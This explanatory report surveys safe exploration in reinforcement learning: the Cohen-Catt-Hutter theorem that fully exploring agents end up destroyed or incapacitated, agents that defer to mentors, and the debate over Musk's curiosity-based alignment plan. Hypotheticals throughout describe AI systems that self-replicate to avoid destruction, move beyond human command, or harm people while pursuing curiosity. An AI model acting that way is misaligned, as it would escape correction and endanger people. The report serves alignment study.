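One metre from an observation, the uncertainty is 80% of the maximum if the length scale L is 1 metre, but 32% if it is 3 metres. The same observation can therefore make a robot more or less cautious, depending on a length scale that someone chose or fitted to other ground. Shinde and colleagues attribute their robot's violations on open ground mainly to poor settings of this kind.

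Neural networks have no such formula, and when several of them agree only because they all lack relevant training data, a penalty for disagreement adds almost nothing to the predicted cost. SAGE's measure of uncertainty may be worse in this respect, because it averages the spread that each network predicts for its own answer, and that average could stay small even where the networks disagree. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be badly calibrated in highly atypical scenes or when sensors fail, so that help comes late or when the car doesn't need it.

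Moving in small steps is reasonable when danger increases gradually. The waiter spills a little more at each speed, so it gets a warning before it spills too much. In Safe Stochastic Explorer's simulated terrain, the robot's danger reading rose towards the centre of each hazard. But a real landmine gives no reading until someone steps on it. The ground a metre away looks and behaves like any other, so a robot that has crossed a hundred safe metres will become more confident about the next one.

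Practice in a simulator can supply some of the missing experience. When As and colleagues trained a robot in one simulated world and then moved it to another with a different motor and different friction, pessimism helped it stay within the safety limit. Without pessimism and a cautious training method, the robot didn't always stay within the limit after the change. But the researchers chose which properties to change, so the result may not extend to differences nobody anticipated. An agent with no simulator, no safe starting policy and no mentor to warn it can avoid its first disaster only by luck.

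### Harm that no sensor records

All these methods need a number that goes up when the agent does harm. In the experiments, that number was based on collisions, tipping angles, spinning too fast, or letting a building get too cold. A robot in someone's home could read a private letter, frighten a child, or throw away a drawing it mistook for scrap paper without raising that number.

Pessimism doesn't protect against this. The error bars describe the agent's uncertainty about what will happen, and the agent may correctly predict that the drawing will end up in the bin. If the cost function has no entry for drawings, the worst plausible cost of throwing them away is zero under every model, so the action counts as safe from the start, and more data won't change that. The proof still holds, but the limit it guarantees doesn't include this harm.

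SOOPER's practical version learns the cost function from experience, which helps if the designers can recognise harm but can't write a formula for it. Somebody still has to supply the examples, which is harder when the harm is delayed. If the robot loosens a pipe and the wall starts to rot six months later, the episode in which it loosened the pipe will be recorded as harmless.

Designers can use a stand-in for the harm they care about. In the container test, the tipping angle stands in for spills and breakages. It works well for rigid containers, but it would let the arm crush a cardboard carton that stayed upright. Designers can also forbid changes that the agent can't undo, or reward it for keeping its options open. Either rule might save the drawing even if the designers never considered drawings. But a ban on irreversible changes would also stop the robot from cooking an egg, and neither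 rule would stop it from reading the letter, since it can put the letter back exactly where it was.

The remaining option is for the agent to ask people. SAGE's fear includes model uncertainty, so with suitable settings it could call for help in an unfamiliar situation even when it predicts no harm. A person watching the robot open its first letter could tell it to stop. But uncertainty falls with practice even if the practice does harm, so if nobody is watching the first few times, the robot will stop asking.

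## Why an agent that tries everything is destroyed or incapacitated

Methods for safe exploration start with some knowledge of what is safe. An agent without any can learn what an action does only by trying it. Most reinforcement learning theory makes this harmless by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. A robot in an ergodic world may fall down a well, but some sequence of actions will always get it out. Other theories assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Under either assumption, no mistake is permanent, so the agent can try everything and recover any lost reward later.

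Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that if an agent explores enough to guarantee that it will eventually act optimally in any environment, it will end up either destroyed or unable to reach anything that could destroy it. The proof relies on one assumption about the environment the agent is in.

### What it means to be optimal in the end

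Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this guarantee. Both use the value of a policy, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from now on, scaled so that 1 means the largest possible reward on every future step. Let V(t) be the value of the agent's policy at step t, given everything that has happened so far, and V*(t) the highest value that any policy could have from the same point. The two definitions are:

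strong asymptotic optimality: V*(t) − V(t) → 0 with probability 1

weak asymptotic optimality: the average of V* − V over the first t steps → 0 with probability 1

The agent must meet the definition in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

Suppose one lever pays out two thirds of the time and another pays out one third. An agent that pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise, is weakly optimal here because the fraction of its steps that are mistakes approaches zero. It isn't strongly optimal, because it keeps making mistakes it could have predicted. An agent that pulls the worse lever with probability 1/t at step t is strongly optimal here, although it will still pull that lever infinitely often.

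Both definitions measure the agent's performance only from its current situation onward. An agent trapped in a pit therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns against taking asymptotic optimality at face value for the same reason.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues make one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: nothing the agent does makes its value approach 1. The environment may pay the maximum reward from time to time, even infinitely often, but it never settles into paying nearly the maximum forever. Given this assumption, the following holds for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent and any event:

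with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible

An event stays accessible if the agent never stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it, and if some fixed plan of limited length has at least a fixed chance, say 1%, of causing it at each opportunity. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible.

The theorem's title comes from applying it to the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, because the theorem covers every reasonable definition. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If the agent is never destroyed, its destruction must have become inaccessible, and they call such an agent "incapacitated". The term suits an agent with ordinary abilities in the real world, which can nearly always find some way to destroy itself and would have to lose a great deal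 of ability before it couldn't. It would be odd for a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself.

The word "incapacitated" doesn't always fit, though. Suppose an agent makes backup copies of itself faster than it could delete them. Its chance of destroying itself within any fixed number of steps shrinks towards zero, so its destruction has become inaccessible by the formal definition, yet most people would call the agent more capable than before. The theorem therefore allows a third outcome, in which the agent becomes too robust to destroy.

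The same theorem applies to harm to others. A robot that tries everything will eventually flood the building it works in if it keeps getting chances to do so.

### Why the agent can't stop trying

Suppose a robot passes an unlabelled switch every day. Each press has a 10% chance of destroying the robot and otherwise does nothing. The robot has pressed it seven times, survived, and settled into a routine with a value of 0.6.

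A second world is identical to the first up to the eighth press, after which the robot gets the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, so it is one of the environments in which the robot must eventually act optimally. If the robot never presses the switch again, it will have the same experiences in both worlds. In the second world, it would then get a value of 0.6, when it could get nearly 1 by walking to the switch and pressing it. This gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot must therefore press the switch an eighth time.

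The same argument applies to the ninth press and every press after that. The chance of surviving 50 presses is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The guarantee has to hold in the second world even if the robot considers that world extremely unlikely. The argument needs the No Heaven assumption because a robot that was already getting the maximum reward forever would lose nothing by ignoring the switch.

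Cohen and colleagues prove the general case, in which the robot must carry out every computable plan, of every length, infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, which must keep trying everything only in situations that take up a lasting share of their time. A weakly optimal robot that passes the switch on one day in ten will also press it until the robot is destroyed. If it passes the switch only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it may leave the switch alone, whereas a strongly optimal robot would still have to press it.

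### Exploring for information in any environment

The theorem matters partly because researchers have spent years designing agents with this guarantee. An agent that takes random actions at a decreasing rate can miss rare opportunities, so the known solutions mostly rely on a probability distribution over possible environments, which the agent updates as it learns.

One of them, BayesExp, normally acts to maximise expected reward given its current beliefs. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes how the agent also keeps calculating how much it could learn by acting purely to gain information. When that amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then returns to pursuing reward. This makes it weakly optimal. An agent based on Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal. It picks an environment at random, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one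 is, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

The first agent proved strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, was the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduced a year before the theorem about destruction. Inq considers expeditions of every length, each planned to yield as much information as possible. The chance that it takes the next step of an m-step expedition is:

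the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and η × expected information gain

Here η is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. Long expeditions are rarer than short ones, and Inq decides again at every step whether to continue. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its chance of exploring falls to zero. The proof requires that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted as it ages.

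*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes another such agent, which predicts its future rewards directly, without modelling the environment. Under certain conditions, its shortfall eventually stays below any small margin the designer chooses in advance. It explores by acting at random at a fixed rate, which is enough by itself to lead to the destruction or incapacitation described in the theorem. With four possible actions and a 1% rate of random action, any given three-step sequence has at least a 1 in 64 million chance of occurring at each opportunity. If the opportunities to carry out a sequence that destroys it never run out, the agent will eventually do so.

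### Giving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different agent, called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It either takes the action with the highest expected reward given its beliefs, or lets a mentor choose. The mentor might be a person or an existing program that people trust. Mentee is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching. Its chance of deferring is a sum over stretches of every length m:

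chance of deferring = sum over m of [1/(m(m + 1)) × average of min(1, η × G/m)]

G is the information Mentee expects to gain from a stretch of m steps under the mentor's control, about the environment and the mentor's policy. The average covers stretches that would start now and those that could have started in the last m − 1 steps. One-step stretches have a weight of 1/2, two-step stretches 1/6 and three-step stretches 1/12, and the weights for all lengths add to 1. If η is 0.1 and Mentee expects 2 bits per step from stretches of every length, it defers to the mentor 20% of the time. Longer stretches are included because the mentor may have to take many steps in a row, perhaps to the far end of a building, before there is anything to learn.

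They prove two things about Mentee, assuming that its horizon doesn't keep growing and that the mentor's true policy is among those it considers possible:

- Its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero.
- In the long run, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.

The first result holds for the same reason that Inq's exploration fades. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately how well both its own policy and the mentor's would do. If the mentor's policy were better, these predictions would show it, and Mentee would switch to that policy.

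The researchers tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each dispenser was at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing an inescapable trap that gave −30 on every step from then on. An agent that walked blindly into five cells would avoid every trap only 33% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents (Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent), which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps.

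Mentee unsurprisingly outperformed the other agents, because the mentor had the one piece of knowledge that they needed and lacked. Mentee also outperformed the mentor, which is more informative because it shows that an agent can learn what is dangerous from a mentor who is bad at the task and still learn to do the task well.

### How much an infinite-time result says about real agents

The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated. A robot with a one in a million chance of destroying itself each day has an even chance of lasting about 1,900 years. An agent like Inq also explores less and less, so it may go for longer and longer periods without trying something that would destroy it.

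Asymptotic optimality doesn't constrain what an agent does in any finite period. A robot could sit still for its first billion steps, then start exploring, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. So no test of a real machine could show whether it has this property. The agents in this report that learn from novelty bonuses aren't guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. An agent whose bonus fades as it learns may leave the switch alone after seven presses.

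The theorem does show that a designer can't have both asymptotic optimality and safety. Researchers already knew that agents designed to keep their total losses low in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, since it ignores past losses and requires only that the agent eventually does as well as it can from where it is, so Cohen and colleagues consider their result more serious.

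In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, one reader objected that people know a lot about the world in advance. Someone who is sure that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow doesn't need to keep testing them. This is a good objection to applying the theorem literally, because the proof depends on the imaginary world in which the eighth press leads to heaven. An agent that could rule that world out could stop pressing. One of the paper's authors replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

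A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted in the same discussion, noted that people often try new foods without knowing whether they will like them, but confident that the food won't kill them. An agent with a good model could explore in the same way, trying things whose outcomes are uncertain but unlikely to be permanent. Algorithms that widen a safe set do roughly this. The approach relies on assumptions about the agent's actual environment, so it loses the guarantee for every computable environment.

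### Whether anyone should want the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues say that one of them wondered as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never be sure and might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to settle the question.

The usual alternative is Bayes-optimality, which means choosing the policy with the highest expected reward given one's initial beliefs. The best-known Bayes-optimal agent is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that considers every computable environment. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever, which the agent initially thinks has a 50% chance, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With rewards discounted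 by 10% per step, trying the second action on the first step is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But after a failed attempt at step 100, the agent puts the chance that the action will ever give a reward at 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent does better to stop trying, and it would never discover a reward that starts at step 1,000.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats stopping exploration as a defect that more exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can fix. Cohen and colleagues think stopping is reasonable, given what happens to agents that don't. In the LessWrong discussion, the researcher Wei Dai asked why they hadn't just recommended Bayes-optimality. The author replied that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some set of initial beliefs, so the label is little help in predicting how much an agent will explore or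 how safe it will be. A Bayes-optimal agent may balance learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to choose the right balance.

I would be a mistake to conclude that designers must pick one of the two, since a mentor can make the choice less stark.

Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that a child who explores may break an arm but not their neck. They do this until the child knows enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

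### When the mentor is ignorant

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. If the mentor doesn't know that a mushroom is poisonous, Mentee may learn about it from the mentor's fatal mistake. A mentor can also be safe without understanding why. A cook who has never mixed two particular cleaning products may not know that they give off a toxic gas together. Mentee learns nothing about the mixture by watching the cook, and the proof doesn't rule out Mentee mixing them later because it wrongly expects a cleaner floor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward.

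Mentee could still meet the second guarantee after such a disaster, because the guarantee compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position. If Mentee were stuck in a pit, the mentor would do no better from there.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address the cleaning products example with an agent that plans for the worst. The agent considers the most probable environments that together account for a share β of its beliefs, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often.

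It also comes with a safety result. Take any event that has never happened and that isn't too complex for the agent's models to recognise. Among the environments the agent considers is one that matches the real world until the event happens, and then pays nothing forever. If p is the probability that the agent initially gives to this environment, then:

chance that the agent never causes the event for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/p

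The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it. But if p is one in a million, a 99% assurance requires β to be 0.99999999. If β is 0.95, the formula gives no assurance unless p is above 5%. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise p. The calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of environments, and the guarantee of good performance sets no limit on how long the agent may take to reach it.

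The rule also applies to good events. The first cure for a disease is as unprecedented as the first toxic cloud, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave both to the mentor. The agent can still improve on familiar behaviour. If heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5 and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent will learn to choose heads more than half the time.

### Guarantees that count the damage

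Later work compares an agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same place but acts independently, so an agent that falls into a pit on the first day counts as having failed. The difference in total reward is called regret. Without help, no agent can guarantee low regret. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing about the doors can only guess which one to choose.

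Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proved a regret bound for agents with an adviser, in a finite set of possible environments with finitely many states. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) allowed for situations that never repeat exactly. It assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even with this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking for help forever or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, both the added risk and the rate of asking can fall to zero.

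The 2025 work extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its agent's average regret per step goes to zero, even when mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. But the bound on total regret grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about 4 million times as many when n is 10.

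### Exploring without a mentor

An agent with nobody to ask can still prepare for the worst case. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. It keeps a set of hypotheses without giving each a probability, and chooses the action with the best worst-case result. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary agents, though only in small problems where actions don't change the state of the world.

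An agent this cautious may never learn that its caution was unnecessary. Suppose staying at home yields a reward of 5 a day, and a one-day trip would reveal whether a new site yields 10 or 0. An agent that judges the trip by its worst plausible outcome stays at home. It learns nothing about the site there, so the worst outcome remains just as plausible the next day. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) calls this a self-confirming trap and argues that the right amount of caution changes as an agent learns.

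In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give the agent the option of doing nothing, which always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is good in familiar situations, and that rewards change only gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm acts only when the situation is familiar enough and the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. The algorithm's average regret goes to zero when situations come from a fixed distribution. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, because the agent has nowhere safe to start learning.

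## Whether a curious AI would be good for humanity

Designers use filters to restrain curiosity, but Elon Musk has argued that curiosity could itself be a safeguard. He thinks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would be safest if it were as curious as possible, because it would find people interesting and not want to lose them.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that scientists' interest rarely benefits the things they study. The alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence could learn whatever it needed without human-like curiosity, so nobody should expect that trait to appear by itself. Others think that powerful agents need curiosity, so designers will build it in, and that this will make the agents harder to align.

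### Musk's proposal

In a 2023 Twitter discussion about his new AI company, xAI, Musk described a plan to build a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI. He expected it to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is far more interesting than Mars (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023).

Musk preferred this to programming an AI with morality, partly because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's opposite in the Super Mario games. The idea is that an AI trained to be good has to represent goodness, and a small disturbance could then make it pursue the opposite. He called curiosity the best safety idea he could come up with, and said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could.

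In November 2025, Musk told Nikhil Kamath in *Elon Musk: A Different Conversation* that an AI should care about truth and beauty as well as curiosity. Caring about beauty would help only if the AI's sense of beauty resembled ours, and formal theories of beauty give little reason to expect that.

He returned to the argument in October 2026 in a podcast with his biographer, Walter Isaacson. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited translation on a Chinese business site, gives his reasons for wanting both truth and curiosity. He says truth matters because training a model to accept two contradictory statements could drive it to extremes. His example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to bring the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and can obey both orders by delivering the crew dead.

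Curiosity gives an AI a goal. Musk expects a curious system to value human civilisation as an example of evolution, and to learn far more from people living on several planets than from a lifeless universe. Isaacson suggested that humans could then survive by staying interesting. Musk agreed, and said the same would apply if our world is a simulation, because whoever ran it would probably shut down dull simulations first.

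Musk also told Isaacson that people would be unable to give orders to a system thousands or millions of times more capable than they are. He said people would likely be in the position of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, where humans mark out a boundary and mostly leave the animals alone. This explains much of the plan's appeal to him, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, people's safety depends on its motives. He doesn't rely on curiosity alone, though. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Brands Sam Altman 'So Deceptive'* (2026) reports that he also proposed having rival laboratories review each other's models before release.

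Musk's emphasis was different when Liel Leibovitz interviewed him in December 2026 for the first episode of the podcast *God Coded*, according to Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026). In 虎嗅网's translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk says he wants to defend reward for merit and freedom of action, thought and speech, and to instil these values in AI. He praises a suggestion he heard years ago at an AI safety conference, that an AI should maximise humanity's total freedom of action, as long as nobody uses that freedom to harm others. His favourite vision of the future is in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

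It is unclear whether Musk means these values to replace curiosity or to accompany it. He concedes that much of the world doesn't share them, so the question he asked in 2023, about whose morality to use, now applies to his own list. But the goal of maximising human freedom would guard against an AI that satisfies its curiosity by studying people in cages.

### Interesting compared with what

For curiosity to protect people, they have to remain more interesting than anything else the AI could do with the same matter and energy. Most people would agree with Musk that Earth is more interesting than Mars, but an AI that could do as it liked with the planet would have more choices than keeping humanity or leaving bare rock.

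Alexander doubts that a curious AI would be good for humanity. He points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments, such as timing how long a rat will swim before it drowns. He expects a curious AI to likewise satisfy its curiosity about human flourishing and then move on, perhaps to taking the Earth apart and building an enormous particle accelerator.

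Suppose the AI learns 100 units of whatever it values in its first year of studying people, and half as much each year after that. The accelerator would yield 1 unit every year. Studying people would yield about 1.6 units in the seventh year and 0.8 in the eighth, so from the eighth year on, the AI would learn more by replacing people with the accelerator.

However, people keep creating new things to study, such as religions, music and machines. If this gave the AI 2 new units every year, it would never prefer the accelerator. Musk's remarks about staying interesting seem to rely on a similar idea. But then humanity has to provide more novelty than any other source a superintelligence could think of, including ones it designs for the purpose. Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizards would be, and suspects that after a thousand years of studying people, an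 AI would find the lizards more appealing.

A curious AI might not need living people even while it was still interested in them. It could dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles, and run simulations, which could be very crude. The citizens in the computer game SimCity are little more than sets of preferences about traffic, and an AI studying traffic would need nothing else. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a short essay by Soares, also argues in a footnote that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a drive to learn.

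Musk could reply that an AI which doesn't yet know what it will want to find out has a reason to keep real humans rather than rely on a simulation. A simulation contains only what its designer knew to put in, and nobody can check it against people who no longer exist. Sparing the Earth would also mean giving up very little energy, as the planet intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. I think this is a better argument than the comparison with Mars, but it supports keeping a sample of humans rather than a civilisation. The AI might be able to answer most of its questions by studying a few thousand people in a sealed habitat, and many of them by studying frozen tissue.

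### Being studied and being looked after

Even an AI that never lost interest in people might treat them badly. Alexander gives the example of fruit flies, which fascinate many scientists but seldom benefit from that interest. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or it might find both interesting and make half of humanity miserable so that it could compare the two halves.

A curious AI might also be interested in the wrong part of us. Fingerprint formation might turn out to be the most complex and unpredictable thing about people, while a few taste receptors could explain everything about their cooking. Alexander imagines such an AI growing a trillion fingers in vats and feeding everyone sludge.

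Giving the AI human tastes wouldn't obviously help. People seem to prefer stories about conflict to stories about contentment, and an AI that shared this preference might stop only a few people from ageing, to see what a society with an immortal ruling class would be like.

People's treatment of chimpanzees, which Musk cites, is a mixed precedent. People leave chimpanzees in peace in well-run reserves, but they have also caged them for medical research and cleared much of the forest that wild ones live in. Curiosity about chimpanzees was compatible with both protecting them and experimenting on them, and the reserves exist largely because some people also cared what happened to the animals.

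An AI that wanted to know how societies develop by themselves might leave people alone for as long as the question interested it, because interfering would spoil its data. But it would have the same reason not to cure a plague or stop a war. This outcome would fall far short of the age of plenty that Musk said he was aiming for.

Alexander thinks that wanting to understand the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as developers don't rely on it alone to keep people safe. They could add concern for human welfare as a second goal. But that concern would then provide most of the protection, and developers would still have to teach an AI to care about people, which curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

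### Which curiosity the training would instil

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious in the intended sense. Developers can reward an AI when it acts curious and penalise it when it doesn't, but many different motives would produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward. Suppose an AI in training uncovers lost Mayan cities, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test of curiosity its developers can think of. The table lists three motives that Alexander thinks could explain such a record.

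| What the AI has learned to want | What it might do once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| To know where every atom in the solar system is, with more weight on what people find interesting | Empty the solar system, leaving nothing to be unsure about |
| To know about things that already exist | Stop people having children, who would only complicate matters |
| To observe complexity, as information theory measures it | Replace people with random noise, which is more complex |

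He calls the last case exaggerated, but suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity would similarly score some dull thing higher than anything a person would find interesting. The noisy television is an example for an agent rewarded for prediction error.

Choosing the right definition also raises again the question of whose values to use. One child may love dinosaurs and be bored by history homework, while another may be the reverse. To give an AI human curiosity, just as to give it human morality, developers would have to reconcile the tastes of many people, turn the result into a training target, and check that the AI had adopted it.

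Alexander acknowledges that every plan for aligning an AI faces some version of this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it worse. If the aim is to make AI follow instructions, developers can practise on today's systems, because customers want that anyway. It is less clear how a maximally curious AI would be useful in an office. Many researchers also hope that a slightly superhuman AI will help them solve alignment, but a curious one might prefer to study insects, or find it just as interesting to work out how to make alignment impossible. Narrowly failing to produce benevolent curiosity could also be unusually harmful, because some similar motivations could lead an AI to perform vivisection.

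Alexander would rather have developers first work on getting AI to follow orders at all. Musk could then order his AI to be curious, and if it started cutting people up, he could tell it to stop. But if he made curiosity its basic goal, he couldn't take that back. The two men disagree about how long orders will work. Musk expects a superintelligence to be beyond anyone's command, in which case obedience only buys time and the AI needs good motives in the end. Alexander's argument is strongest for systems built before that point, when people can still correct a mistake.

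An obedient AI also gives power to whoever commands it, which Musk apparently wants to avoid. Alexander respects this, but replies that choosing an AI's permanent goal exercises the same power indirectly, without the chance to change one's mind. Obedient AI might lead to a world where everyone has their own AI and gives it different orders. Alexander thinks that would be more likely to go well than trying to settle on a single goal for the future now.

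Alexander sees little evidence of the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and when he tried to trick it into praising Hitler, it refused. One person's informal test of a 2023 chatbot is weak evidence. His stronger reply is that if training an AI towards a goal makes that goal easy to flip, curiosity should be easy to flip too, which would produce an AI that hates interesting things and covers the cities in moon dust.

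Alexander does agree with Musk that an AI's values shouldn't be permanently fixed at those of today's developers. People who had mostly good principles but accepted slavery eventually noticed the contradiction and changed their minds. Alexander hopes an AI could one day reason about morality the same way, starting from good principles. But he wouldn't begin with this approach either, because he thinks developers would get it wrong.

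### Finding things out without being curious

Musk wants to train an AI to be curious. In his essay, Soares argues against a more common hope, that any sufficiently intelligent machine will become curious by itself because nothing can learn without curiosity. People use the word "curiosity" for something they enjoy and value for its own sake, for a drive that evolution gave to animals, and for behaviours that help work out how the world operates. A capable AI needs the behaviours, because it has to notice when something surprises it and keep investigating until it has an explanation. But it won't necessarily have the drive, or value discovery as people do.

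He draws a parallel with survival. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, so a robot with the goal of fetching coffee will avoid stepping in front of trucks. It can do this without any fear of death, by working out that being hit would stop it from getting the coffee.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* (2025), part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the argument in detail. Instead of having a drive to explore, an AI could estimate the value of the information it might gain. An obvious objection is that nobody could have estimated the value of many of the best discoveries beforehand. For example, someone might notice an odd patch of dirt, dig for no particular reason, and find treasure.

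People already have a sense of which oddities deserve attention. They are very curious about a strange squawk from the bathroom, slightly curious about a discoloured patch of ground, and not interested in finding their hand still attached to their wrist in the morning. Evolution tuned these instincts over a huge number of lives. An AI could decide what to investigate without taking delight in the search. It could look at the record of lucky discoveries, conclude that unexplained noises are usually worth checking and that odd patches of ground are worth it when digging takes little effort, and revise this policy as results came in.

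A curious AI might also direct its curiosity better than people do. Human curiosity is older than science and hasn't adapted to it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and that students who learn the real explanation often find the mathematics dull, though it is far more useful.

An AI that already sought out useful information wouldn't want to add a curiosity drive either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding one to taking a pill that makes people feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People open car doors to drive somewhere, such as to the shops, and the pill wouldn't help with that. Someone who became addicted to it might stand in the car park opening and closing the door all day. A curiosity bonus can keep an agent in front of a television in much the same way, as with Pathak and Burda's agents.

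Without curiosity as a drive, an AI loses interest in something when studying it no longer serves its goal, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maker did. The supplement has a similar example, an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It would study people too, but only as long as they might know something about cheesecake.

Yudkowsky and Soares are less certain of this than their title suggests. They think a superintelligence would most likely use a plain calculation of value in place of curiosity, but they allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. In a footnote, they add that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. They are more confident that any such instincts would differ from human curiosity.

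They also suggest that an AI which began with a curiosity drive might replace it with something more efficient. That seems right if the AI explores out of habit, in the service of other goals, since it has every reason to switch to a better method. But they argue that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that had come to value discovery itself should refuse to give it up. So the argument is strong against expecting curiosity to appear unprompted, but weaker against Musk's proposal to build it in.

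### Whether designers will put it there anyway

Some people who work on alignment accept that a mature superintelligence could plan its way to every useful discovery, but ask how it would become one. A young agent can't calculate the value of information, because it doesn't yet know enough about the world to guess which discoveries would be useful. A curiosity term in the reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Evolution seems to have produced curiosity even in animals much simpler than humans. Designers have already used curiosity rewards in agents that play games like Montezuma's Revenge, and on this view they will use them again in more powerful systems because they work.

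People who hold this view don't find it comforting. A company that wanted an AI to make money might reward it for a rising bank balance and, to help it learn, for discovering new things. The resulting agent would have two drives, neither of which is concern for people and one of which is unlike anything in human nature.

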